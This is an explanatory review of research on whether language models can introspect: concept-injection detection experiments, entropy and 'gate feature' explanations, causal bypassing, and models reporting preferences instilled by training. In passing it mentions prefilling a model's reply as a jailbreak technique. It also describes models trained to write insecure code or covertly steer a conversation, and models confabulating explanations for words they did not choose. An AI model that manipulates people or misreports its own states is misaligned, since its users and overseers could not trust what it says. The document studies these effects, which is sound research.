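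The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and concepts. A repetition counted only if it contained the exact sentence. A second model scored the other answer by choosing which of ten words was most closely related to it, so guessing would have succeeded 10% of the time. All the Claude models got both answers right at rates well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The planted concept had therefore not replaced the sentence. The results depend on the wording, though, since removing the instruction "Answer immediately" made the Opus models do considerably worse.

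This experiment doesn't test detection, because a model that merely has an impulse to say "bread" will give a good answer when asked for a word. But it has an advantage over the main experiment, because Lindsey planted the concept only on the sentence. Nothing was pushing the model towards "bread" while it answered, so the concept must have reached the answer through the cached activations.

Models are worse at telling planted concepts apart from pictures. *Did I See It or Think It?* asked six models that process images to report what they saw, whether they detected a planted thought, and what the thought was. In 35% of trials with a plain grey image, Gemma-3-27B detected and named the concept without claiming to see it. It gave 3 false alarms in 972 trials. When the image showed an unrelated object, the success rate fell to 3%.

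Gemma also confused planted concepts with what it saw in pictures, in both directions, which shows that a model can get the content of a thought right and still be wrong about where it came from. When the added vector was a tenth as long as the activations it was added to, the model never reported the planted concept as visible. It did so in 23% of trials at a fifth of their length and in 51% at two fifths. With a reworded prompt, the model claimed to detect a planted thought for 93% of pictures with nothing planted, reporting associations with what it saw, such as "temptation" for an apple.

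Newer models don't necessarily do better. Qwen3.5-35B, which is newer than Gemma 3, detected 28% of the planted concepts. It gave the exact word in only 6% of trials, but in 10.7% when the prompt asked only for the first word that came to mind. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B detected fewer than 3%. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, which suggests some improvement among Claude models, but among the others, more capable models were not consistently better. He ran the experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so they provide little evidence about the Claude models people use now.

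### Disowning a word

In the previous experiments, researchers asked models directly about their thoughts. Lindsey also looked for a case in which a model uses information about its earlier state for something other than answering such questions. Users can sometimes write part of a model's reply, a common way to jailbreak a model. A model that could recognise words it hadn't chosen would be harder to manipulate.

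Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually said it was an accident. But if he had planted the concept of bread while the model was reading the original sentence, Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up an explanation for why bread had come to mind.

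Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. To rule out an effect from just any disturbance, he compared planting the matching concept with planting an unrelated one, and the matching concept made the model less likely to call the word an accident. Planting the concept later, during the question about whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore seems to have depended on something from before the word appeared. The best layer for planting the concept was slightly over halfway through the model's layers, earlier than in the main experiment, which suggests a different mechanism.

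This is good evidence of a private route, because the visible text was the same with and without the planted concept, so it gave a reader no reason to change their mind about whether "bread" was an accident. It is less clear what the model learned. Its claim was false, since Lindsey had written the word. At best, the model detected that a matching concept had been active beforehand.

The results also don't show that the model consulted an earlier intention. It could have recalculated how natural "bread" was as a response to the sentence, using activations that now represented the sentence as related to bread. Lindsey allows for reading a stored prediction, recomputing one, or something in between. He checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, but a model may retain a sentence's words while representing its meaning differently.

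### When the injection ends before the question

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested detection through the model's cached activations. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and planted a concept in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed an opening message and a short reply they had written for it. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it detected a thought in its previous message. They supplied the first words of the answer, "The answer is", and measured the probability that the next word was "yes".

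The words were the same with and without the injection, and no planted vector was applied during the question or the answer. Any difference therefore had to come from the activations stored during the first exchange.

With a plain explanation of the experiment, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without a planted concept and 0.3% with one. Adding the summary of Lindsey's paper and a document describing how a transformer can use information from earlier tokens raised the probability to 0.8% without a planted concept and 39.9% with one. If half of the trials contain a planted concept, an answer with these probabilities provides about 0.21 bits of information about whether a given trial contains one. Disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect, since across 16 prompts, planted concepts raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 21.1 percentage points, while random vectors of the same size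 raised it by 0.24.

Other results make it doubtful that the model learned where to look by understanding the explanation. The researchers tried four ways of describing the experiment and six document conditions, including no document. When they asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the average of the success rates with and without a planted concept was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless placeholder Latin, the best document for this question. They suggest, but haven't tested, that explicitly mentioning manipulation of a model's internals may trigger a trained habit of denying inner states, which a persuasive document can then overcome. They also concede that a model could answer the question about salience from the ordinary effect of having a concept active, without detecting that anyone had planted it.

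Among larger models, the same document raised the average success rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 55% to 89% but lowered that of Llama-3.3-70B from 75% to 38%. With the document, Llama answered "yes" in 97% of the cases where nothing was planted, so a prompt that helps one model report its state may only make another more likely to answer "yes".

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also examined the model's intermediate layers with the *logit lens*, which turns a layer's activations into word scores as if they were the output of the last layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48, came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, and then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. With the plain prompt, the model therefore answered "no" even though "yes" had been strongly represented a few layers earlier.

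The intermediate layers also carried information about which concept the researchers had planted. In a separate test, the model chose from a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order. At layer 62, its choices carried 0.61 bits of information about the planted concept with the plain prompt and 1.05 bits with the explanation, out of a possible 3.17. This rules out a signal that indicates only that something is odd. But accuracy varied widely by concept. With the explanation, "programming" got 99.7% of the probability when it was planted, though it also averaged 43% across all nine planted concepts. "Cats" and "bread" each got less than 1% when they were planted. On average, the right concept got about 30%, compared with 11% by chance.

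These readings show what information is available inside the model, which is easily mistaken for what the model knows about itself. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations on one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence had changed. They also trained a simple classifier to find the answer in the model's activations. Early in the model's training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). On an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was still right 37.2% of the time. An untrained network has no self-knowledge, so finding a trace of the change in a model's activations is very weak evidence of self-knowledge.

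The logit lens result is somewhat stronger evidence, because the answer "yes" to a question about injection appears in the intermediate layers, and finding it didn't require training a classifier. But later tokens can make little use of this signal, because it peaks near the last layers and fades before the answer.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) planted a pain state that changed a model's behavior and that a classifier could still detect at the point where the model formed its answer. Training could teach the model to name the state without error. But no way of asking produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

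Training also affects whether information inside a model reaches its answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that before Gemma3-27B was trained to act as an assistant, it claimed to detect a planted thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. After that training, the false alarms disappeared. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests from the trained model's activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. This suggests that the trained model's tendency to refuse had kept information out of its answers.

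However, a model may not need this later training for every kind of report. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, OLMo's finished base model, which had not had this training, correctly identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time in the most favourable setting. It could locate a change, although base models in other experiments could not report whether one had occurred.

### Which design isolates a private route

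The experiments differ in how long the injection lasts and in what the model could have read before the answer that counts.

| Experiment | When the researchers plant the concept | Text before the scored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, detection | From the question to the end of the reply | The prompt and whatever the model has written so far |
| Lindsey, thoughts and text | While the model reads the sentence | The same prompt in every condition |
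| Lindsey, supplied word | While the model reads the sentence | The same prompt and supplied word in every condition |
| *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* | At one of ten tokens | The same prompt in every condition |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | During the first exchange only | The same exchange and supplied opening in every condition |

For detection, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' design isolates a private route better than Lindsey's main experiment does. They fix all the text before the answer, so they don't need a grader to judge whether the model revealed the concept too early. They also end the injection before asking, so the vector can't act directly on the answer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* has the same advantages, though its question is about the location of a change.

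The cache preserves the planted state, so the model may be reading a stored copy rather than remembering a state that no longer exists. This access is still private, because someone reading the text cannot see the copy.

Lindsey's main experiment has a different strength because the model answers in its own words. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the probability of one word after an opening they had written, and tested naming with a list of nine options. Opus 4.1 had to report that it noticed a planted concept, and name it, without a prewritten opening or a list. This makes its answers more like ordinary self-reports, although only its opening claim is as well protected from the influence of the model's own text as the measurements by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.

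## Whether detecting a change amounts to knowing one's own state

The experiments with fixed text suggest that a planted concept reaches a model's answer by a private route. Singh and colleagues argue that such a route is necessary for introspection but not sufficient, because a very simple mechanism could also provide one.

### A rule that would pass the test

A list of activations has a length in the geometric sense. The list (3, 4), for example, has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Suppose someone adds the following rule to a model's software, where h is the list at some layer and θ is a fixed limit:

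if ‖h‖ > θ, print "my activations were altered"

If a researcher adds (6, 8) to (3, 4), the result is (9, 12), which has length 15. A rule that prints a sentence whenever the length exceeds 10 would print it here. That report would be accurate, grounded and internal in Lindsey's terms, but it is hard to believe that the rule gives the model any knowledge of its own state.

Singh and colleagues point out that everything a language model does depends on its activations, so a path from activations to words does not distinguish introspection from other outputs. When a model judges that a film review is positive, its answer is a readout of its activations, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on them. They therefore add a condition, *second-order computation*, which requires the report to come from a second-order representation, such as one that represents the model as having guessed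 its answer.

They explain this by comparison with *reflection*, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program for a shop might multiply a price by a tax rate without having a description of either value. A reflective program can also obtain a description of its own values and act on it. For example, it can detect that its value called "price" is still empty and respond by prompting for one. A transformer always uses its activations, as the ordinary program uses the price, but the condition requires that it also represent them.

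This is close to Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation. But the threshold rule would also pass his test for that criterion, because it answers the detection question correctly without any impulse to say the planted word.

One worry is that any mechanism looks like a mere relay when described in enough detail. For example, the mechanism Nichols and Stich propose for human introspection only copies a sentence and puts "I desire that" in front of it. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They ask whether calling something a representation explains anything that calling it a reliable cause does not. A bimetallic strip bends as the temperature changes, but saying that it represents the temperature adds little unless some system uses it as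 a stand-in for temperature.

They suggest evidence that would help show that a feature stands for "my processing is abnormal". The feature should respond to various kinds of abnormality, and the rest of the model should use it, for example to hedge its answers. It should also track the abnormality itself and not just a cue that usually goes with it. The threshold rule fails this last test. If a researcher adds (−6, −8) to (3, 4), the result is (−3, −4), which still has length 5, so the rule prints nothing even though the state has changed a great deal.

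The argument is only against the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect themselves. Someone who agrees with Carruthers or Byrne can accept it and still say that models have a less demanding kind of self-knowledge.

### When the prompt plants the thought

In Lindsey's detection experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated these claims by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but opened the prompt with twenty sentences telling the model to obsess about a concept, such as "You can't stop thinking about [concept]."

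Llama-3.1-70B clearly reproduced the original effect, and Qwen3-32B did so with one of two wordings. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, while Qwen2.5-72B nearly always answered that nothing had happened. When the only answers allowed were "injection" and "no injection", the models often reported an injection in trials that manipulated only the prompt. Gemma did so in 48.5% of these trials but reported only 10.9% of real injections. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 32.9% and 35.8%.

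A model might choose "injection" in these trials only because it has no better option. The researchers therefore told the models that a third of the trials would involve an injection, a third a manipulated prompt and a third neither, and asked them which kind each trial was. The table gives the results for two Llama models with the same wording. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding or invalid answers.

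| Model | What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompt manipulation | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nothing | 43.0% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Injection | 39.6% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
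| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt manipulation | 32.2% | 30.1% | 34.8% |

The smaller model answered "injection" about equally often whatever the researchers had done. The larger one detected most injections but attributed them to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports track something unusual in general, not interventions on their activations specifically.

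The larger model's results are a little better than this suggests. It answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt. If the three kinds of trial are equally common, this answer is right about 58% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But its 40.2% has a spread of about 15 percentage points, and the researchers report the best result from many combinations of layer and strength.

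A model can recognise a prompt-only trial without introspection, because the twenty sentences are in the prompt. Yet Llama-3.1-70B answered "nothing" in 55% of these trials, so part of its trouble may have been with understanding the task.

Singh and colleagues add that a model could fail to identify the source of a disturbance and still be monitoring its own state. A woman may know that there is a tune in her head without knowing whether she remembered it or just heard it on a neighbour's radio. They also say that passing the test would not have settled the matter. Two threshold rules, one for each kind of manipulation, might tell the manipulations apart without representing anything.

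### Noticing that something is unusual, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* that models can detect an injection without knowing which concept was injected, much as a person can be sure that something is bothering her without knowing what it is. They tested two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B, on Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 others. Neither model claimed to detect a thought in the trials without an injection. But when they did detect one, they often named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 specific wrong answers, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%.

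Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a default word. When asked to "Name a word", it gives "apple" a probability of 97%. This doesn't explain Llama's answers, since Llama gives "apple" only 0.01% in response to the same request. Even when "apple" is excluded, Qwen's wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had planted. Lederman and Mahowald infer that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the mechanism registers something unusual without identifying it. If it were sensitive to the concept, they argue, wrong guesses should be related to the right answer, as "lake" is to "oceans".

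The grading weakens this argument. Another model marked the answers and was instructed to accept anything "in the same semantic neighborhood" as correct. It would presumably have accepted "lake", so near misses were unlikely to appear among the wrong answers.

Experiments that separate detecting from naming are better evidence. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen detected planted concepts about as often as before. But it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in layer 50 or later, while stopping early made no significant difference for layers 20 to 40. The timing of the names also supports separating the two. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into a reply and correct ones about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer, so the active vector had longer to push the model away from its default and towards the right word before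 it gave a correct name.

The model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested could pick the injected concept from a list more often than chance after the injection had ended, which seems to show some access to content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection may persist even if the introspective mechanism cannot use them. That is possible, but without an independent way to tell which mechanism produced an answer, the same objection would apply whenever a model named the concept correctly.

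It is also unclear whether the models were detecting something about themselves. In another version of the experiment, the researchers showed Qwen a conversation with a second, fictional model and asked whether anyone had planted a thought in that model. Qwen had no evidence either way, but it often said yes when the researchers were injecting a concept into Qwen itself. One explanation is that the injection changes which words Qwen predicts, so a normal conversation looks odd.

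Qwen said yes more often when asked about itself than about the other model, by as much as 51 percentage points for injections in layer 25. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence of direct access to internal states. They later became less confident, because longer prompts that asked Qwen about itself also produced few detections in the early layers. Prompt length may therefore have caused much of the difference. With a short prompt about another model, the gap shrank but often remained.

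They also asked Qwen whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, after the same introduction saying that about half of the trials were controls. Qwen always said no when nothing had been injected into it, but said yes in up to 12–16% of trials when something had. It detected thoughts planted in itself about 30–60% of the time, so a bias towards accepting strange claims explains some of those detections but probably not most.

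Lederman and Mahowald argue that a content-agnostic mechanism fits leading theories of human introspection. In their comparison with Nisbett and Wilson's account, the model has a real signal that something has happened but confabulates the answer "apple" when it says what.

The comparison with the students who named "Tide" works better for the confabulation than for the signal, because the students gave no sign of having noticed anything unusual. Content-agnostic detection also doesn't fit every theory of introspection. With Nichols and Stich's mechanism, a person would know what she wanted, not merely that she wanted something. Carruthers's view may be a closer match, with the signal as a cue that the model misinterprets. A model that has only a cue that its state is unusual may know that much about itself, but it doesn't know which thought it is having.

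### Could uncertainty explain the "yes"?

Explaining the results may not even require a signal that something is unusual. *Introspection or entropy?*, a study of 14 open models, proposes that an injection simply makes a model less sure of its answers. *Entropy* here measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next words, so it rises as the model becomes less certain.

Let g be a model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If these are the only possible answers and the temperature is 1, the probability of "yes" is

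P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

The proposal is that injections shrink g towards zero. A model with g = −8 says "yes" about 0.03% of the time. If an injection shrinks g to −2, the model says "yes" about 12% of the time without detecting a thought. It has only become less confident in "no", as it might with any question. After it says "yes", the injected vector is still active and pushes it towards naming the planted concept, which the study calls *concept leakage*.

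To test this, the study compared how far an injection moved g for the detection question and for factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?". The difference averaged 0.013 points across all the models, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but individual models showed large differences in opposite directions. The detection question moved 4.14 points further towards "yes" than the factual ones in Qwen-1.7B, and 2.83 points less far in Qwen-32B. A question's starting value of g was a good predictor of how far g moved, with the firmest "no" answers moving furthest.

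Lindsey counted answers, but the study measured g, because the same change in g affects the chance of a "yes" much more when the answer is uncertain than when it is firm. Suppose an injection adds 4 to g on two questions. If the first starts at −10, the chance of a "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, too small a rise to notice in a few hundred trials. If the second starts at −3, the chance rises from 5% to 73%.

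The study also asked models whether they detected a thought about a given concept, such as oceans, after planting either that concept or a very different one, such as masquerades. No model moved significantly further towards "yes" when the concepts matched. This result supports the content-agnostic view without depending on how a grader treats near misses.

The last experiment reversed the questions, asking "Was this a control trial?" and "Is the Earth round?" If injections merely favoured "yes", these answers should also have moved towards "yes". If injections instead shrank g, a confident "yes" should have become less confident. Results for individual models were messy: Gemma-1B moved towards "yes" on both kinds of question, and an injection made Qwen-14B more likely to say it was in a control trial. But when the study plotted each question by its starting value of g, g mostly moved towards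 zero, whether it started positive or negative.

Shrinking g can't be the whole explanation, because it can never make "yes" more likely than "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Gemma3-27B detected the concept "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none. A general loss of confidence would not raise the detection rate to 97%, and it wouldn't obviously affect the two concepts so differently.

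Lower confidence also doesn't easily explain results from tests that don't ask for a "yes". A commenter on *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes planting a concept in one of five sentences and asking the model which one. A less confident model should guess more evenly among the five, but the commenter found that larger models were more accurate. The commenter thinks success requires genuine access to internal states. The model may be using a private route, but a threshold rule that checked each sentence separately would also succeed.

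A member of Pearson-Vogel's team raised a different objection in the comments on *Introspection or entropy?*. The study leaves the injection on while the model answers, which adds noise to the answer and makes concept leakage possible. The team's own experiment avoids both problems by ending the injection before the question.

The study also didn't include any Claude models. In the discussion under *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, one participant noted that the mismatch test on Claude would be decisive, but that only someone at Anthropic could run it. The post reports no successes in 400 trials with that Llama model, and tentatively suggests that the ability comes from how Anthropic trains its models. The failure to replicate conflicts with Lederman and Mahowald's results for the same model, perhaps because the concepts were inserted at different layers. The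 post lists layers from 70 to 100, whereas Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama named concepts best at layer 30 and had its largest first-person advantage around layers 40 to 50. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) reports a 20% success rate for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which is also hard to reconcile with the ability being unique to Anthropic's training.

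### Inside the detector

Behaviour alone can't show whether a "yes" comes from a representation of the model's state, so researchers have also looked for the parts of the model that produce it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma3-27B, then intervened on later components in two ways. Resetting a component to its value without an injection tested whether detection depended on it. Copying a component's value from a run with an injection into a run without one tested whether this was enough to make the model claim to detect a thought.

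No single attention component was critical. The step that follows attention in each layer mattered more. Resetting this step in layer 45 cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer. The layer 45 step was also the only component that significantly raised detection when the researchers copied it into a run without an injection.

The researchers then used a tool that breaks this step down into *features*, each of which responds to a particular pattern in the activations. They found a group they call *gate features*, which push the model towards "no". These are typically most active without an injection and become less active as an injection gets stronger. When the researchers reset the top 200 gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' reduced values into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought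 in up to 25.1% of them. The 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" had almost no effect. So Gemma seems to report a thought mainly because the features that normally push it towards "no" have been suppressed.

A much larger set of features, the hundreds of thousands of *evidence carriers*, switches off the gates. Each carrier becomes more active as an injection in some particular direction gets stronger. Some are specific to a concept, such as features for geological terms that respond when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and changes of subject. Removing the whole set roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Removing a few of the top carriers reduced detection only slightly, so the gates apparently add up many weak signals.

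The researchers ruled out the length of the planted vectors as an explanation for detection, and also ruled out a rule based on a single direction. Such a rule would detect a vector v if w · v > θ, for some fixed direction w and positive threshold θ. It could never detect both v and its opposite, since w · (−v) = −(w · v). The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and planted the difference between them and, separately, its opposite. Gemma detected both for 23.3% of the pairs.

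Naming a concept depends on largely different components, in later layers, than detecting a change does. When the researchers started Gemma's reply with a claim that it detected a thought, resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detecting and naming, although some of the evidence carriers are sensitive to content.

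The circuit also partly fits the entropy account, since less active gates make the model less confident in answering "no". Many gates respond to ordinary negative answers, so an injection might also reduce their activity when the question is about the shape of the Earth. Testing this would show how much the two explanations overlap. But a general loss of confidence would not require hundreds of thousands of features that each respond to a change in a particular direction.

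Training seems to build the circuit. In tests on OLMo-3.1-32B, models first learned to tell injections from controls when developers trained them on pairs of answers, favouring one and discouraging the other. In one comparison, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate after this training, but 13.5 points below it after training on the favoured answers alone. Gemma's main gate also behaves much less like a gate before the model's later training. Perhaps training on pairs teaches a model to answer "no" reliably, so that a disturbance can show up as a departure from that answer.

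So far, these components look more like something that reacts to the model's state than something that represents it. Many different injections suppress the same gates, which provides some of the generality that Singh and colleagues ask for. But the experiments show that the gates control whether the model says "no", not that the model uses them as information about its own processing. The texts that activate the individual features concern rocks, interjections or people answering "no", and have little to do with a model's state. A representation of "something has altered my state" could still be spread across many features, and labelling them one at a time would not reveal it.

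*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* says that simulated and genuine introspection are difficult to tell apart and that it is somewhat unclear how to define the difference. It concludes only that Gemma's reports depend on its internal states in a nontrivial way, which would also be true of a circuit that merely reacts to a change.

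## Whether self-reports depend on the preferences they describe

A planted concept normally lasts no longer than a conversation. People often ask a model about more permanent traits, such as whether it prefers risky options to safe ones. Researchers can give a model such a preference by training it on examples of choices, then ask the model about it in a new conversation. If the model answers correctly, it didn't infer the answer from its earlier choices, because the new conversation contains none of them, but its answer may still not depend on the preference.

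### A true report with the wrong cause

Suppose developers train a model on thousands of examples of someone choosing a gamble over a guaranteed payment. The training makes the model choose gambles and also gives it a separate belief, "I like risk", which it repeats whenever anyone asks. The report is true, and the model doesn't infer it from the visible text. But if a later change made the model cautious without changing the belief, the model would still say that it liked risk.

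*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) calls this problem causal bypassing. An intervention, in this case the training, changes a state of the model and also leads the model to describe that state accurately, but the state itself doesn't cause the description. To distinguish such a report from one that depends on the preference, researchers would have to change the preference and the model's belief about it separately.

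| What researchers do | What the model chooses | Its report, if grounded in the preference | Its report, if it comes from a stored belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train it on risky choices | Gambles | "I like risk" | "I like risk" |
| Then reverse only the preference | Safe options | "I like safety" | "I like risk" |
| Or erase only the belief | Gambles | "I like risk" | "I don't know" |

Most training experiments only repeat the first row with different preferences, where both explanations predict the same answer. Even if a hundred models with different preferences all described themselves correctly, every report could still come from a stored belief.

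People can make the same kind of report. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has read about it may correctly say that she is using it, but only because she knows that people generally do. Morris and Plunkett argue that grounded reports are more likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar situations, because training can't give a model a stored belief about every situation it will meet.

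Causal bypassing also happens in practice. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* describes models that learned to report how active one of their artificial neurons was on a given word. After ordinary training on correct answers, their reports on new text closely followed the real values. The researchers then replaced those values with random ones. Reports on some neurons in early layers followed the new values, but reports for late layers and earlier words were no better than chance. The models had apparently learned to estimate the neuron's activity from other signals that usually accompany it. Training on replaced values largely fixed this, but the ability didn't extend to neurons or layers left out of the training.

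### Which experiments rule out a bypass?

Morris and Plunkett recommend finding an intervention that changes a model's state but couldn't plausibly produce a correct report except through that state. They originally thought that only Lindsey's experiment on detecting injected concepts met this condition. One of his concept vectors, for example, stood for text in capital letters, which has nothing to do with the idea of an injection, so they saw no way for it to directly cause a model to report one. They considered a model's naming of the concept much weaker evidence.

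A commenter on their post objected that the model might claim to detect a thought only to get a chance to mention the concept. The commenter imagined a playwright who has bet that she can work the word "aardvark" into a play about a brain surgeon. She writes a scene in which the surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he feels anything. She has the patient say yes because he can then say that he sees an aardvark, so his answer doesn't report anyone's experience.

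Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post accepting that even the detection result might not avoid the problem. Lindsey's follow-up, in which the model could discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, makes the playwright explanation less likely. The commenter agreed that this was decent evidence but still wanted more experiments. Experiments also need to rule out a different kind of bypass, in which an injection only makes a model less sure of answering "no".

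### Describing a trained tendency

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained models to behave in certain ways without describing the behaviour to them. Some models learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one, from examples that didn't say which option was risky. Others learned to write insecure computer code, or to play a game of getting someone to say a particular word without saying it themselves. In new conversations, the models could often describe what they had learned. For example, those trained on gambles described themselves as risk-seeking. Betley and colleagues said it was unclear whether the models were introspecting when they answered, or whether the same training data had produced the behaviour and the description separately.

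There is some evidence that the behaviour and the description have a common cause inside the model. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the risk experiment with Gemma 3 12B. They found that the training mostly added the same vector to the model's activations, whatever the text was about. Adding such a vector to a model without this training could produce both the choices and the matching self-description, so the model doesn't need a separately stored belief.

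However, the vector from a model trained to play safe pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering", so it might have pushed the model towards the right word when someone asked about its preference, like the model that was merely pushed into saying "love". If so, the vector would cause both the choices and the report, and the model would not need to represent its own preference to report it correctly.

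Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that single vectors also worked for insecure code and the word game. The best ones produced accurate self-descriptions in 87% of answers about code and 61–66% of answers about the game. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions, and using one in place of the other gave accurate answers only 10–22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts instead of having a unified self-awareness. But separate vectors are also compatible with a general ability to report preferences, just as a person may use the same ability to report both hunger and anger.

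### Preferences chosen at random

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for much more detailed reports. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between flats. The options differed in five respects, such as size and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a weight between −100 and +100 at random for each. The character preferred whichever option had the higher score:

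score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each w is a weight, and each x is the option's value for that attribute on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of +80 and ceiling height a weight of −40, and two flats differ only in these two attributes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first flat has 0.9 for light and 0.5 for height, so it scores 72 − 20 = 52. The second has 0.4 and 0.1, so it scores 32 − 4 = 28, and Macbeth chooses the first.

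The models saw 50 choices for each character but never the weights. The researchers used each model's choices between new pairs of options to estimate the weights it was using. In separate conversations, they showed the model further pairs and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it state a choice. The table gives the correlations.

| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
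|---|---|---|
| Weights used and weights assigned | .84 | .87 |
| Weights reported and weights used | .54 | .50 |
| Weights an untrained copy reported and weights the trained model used | .10 | −.01 |
| Weights reported and weights used, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |

Common sense can't explain the models' accuracy, because they were as likely to learn that Macbeth liked low ceilings as high ones. The untrained copies' reports were almost unrelated to the trained models' choices, which confirms this. The trained models' reports were still far from complete. They accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights GPT-4o was using at a correlation of .54, and about 55% at .74.

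The last row comes from a second round of training, in which the models saw correct reports for half of the characters and then had to report on the other half. This training also raised the correlation for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to supply themselves, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues take this as a sign of a more general ability. But the weights in this test were not random, so a model could use the same common sense to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and to say what he would care about. The extra training might mainly have taught it how to express those preferences as numbers.

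Asking for the report in a new conversation prevents a model from rereading its choices, so these are not output-mediated self-reports. But training changed the model permanently, so it still has anything it stored along with the preferences. It might have stored "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" as a fact about a fictional character, much as someone could learn what he likes by reading his shopping decisions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models were introspecting, and that the training might have given the models a disposition to report the right weights without introspecting.

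### Accurate choices before accurate reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used the same task to look for a physical difference between models that report accurately and models that don't. They trained Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 characters, but not on self-reports, and compared versions saved at different points in training. *Decision performance* is the correlation between the assigned weights and the weights the model used. *Faithfulness* is the correlation between the weights the model used and the weights it reported, so it measures accuracy but not grounding.

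At checkpoint 1000, decision performance was already 0.82, but faithfulness was only about 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, they had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, respectively. The model learned to make most of the right choices well before it could describe them accurately, which shows that having a preference doesn't guarantee an accurate report of it. Smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well, but they never became as accurate at reporting their preferences. The reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions tended to be the reverse of their choices, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

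The early failure depended on whether the model could write out its reasoning before answering. When it could, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, at least in the one run the researchers tested. The model may have worked through some choices in its reasoning and inferred the weights from them, as Bem thought people do. If so, written reasoning let it work out its preferences before it could do so privately.

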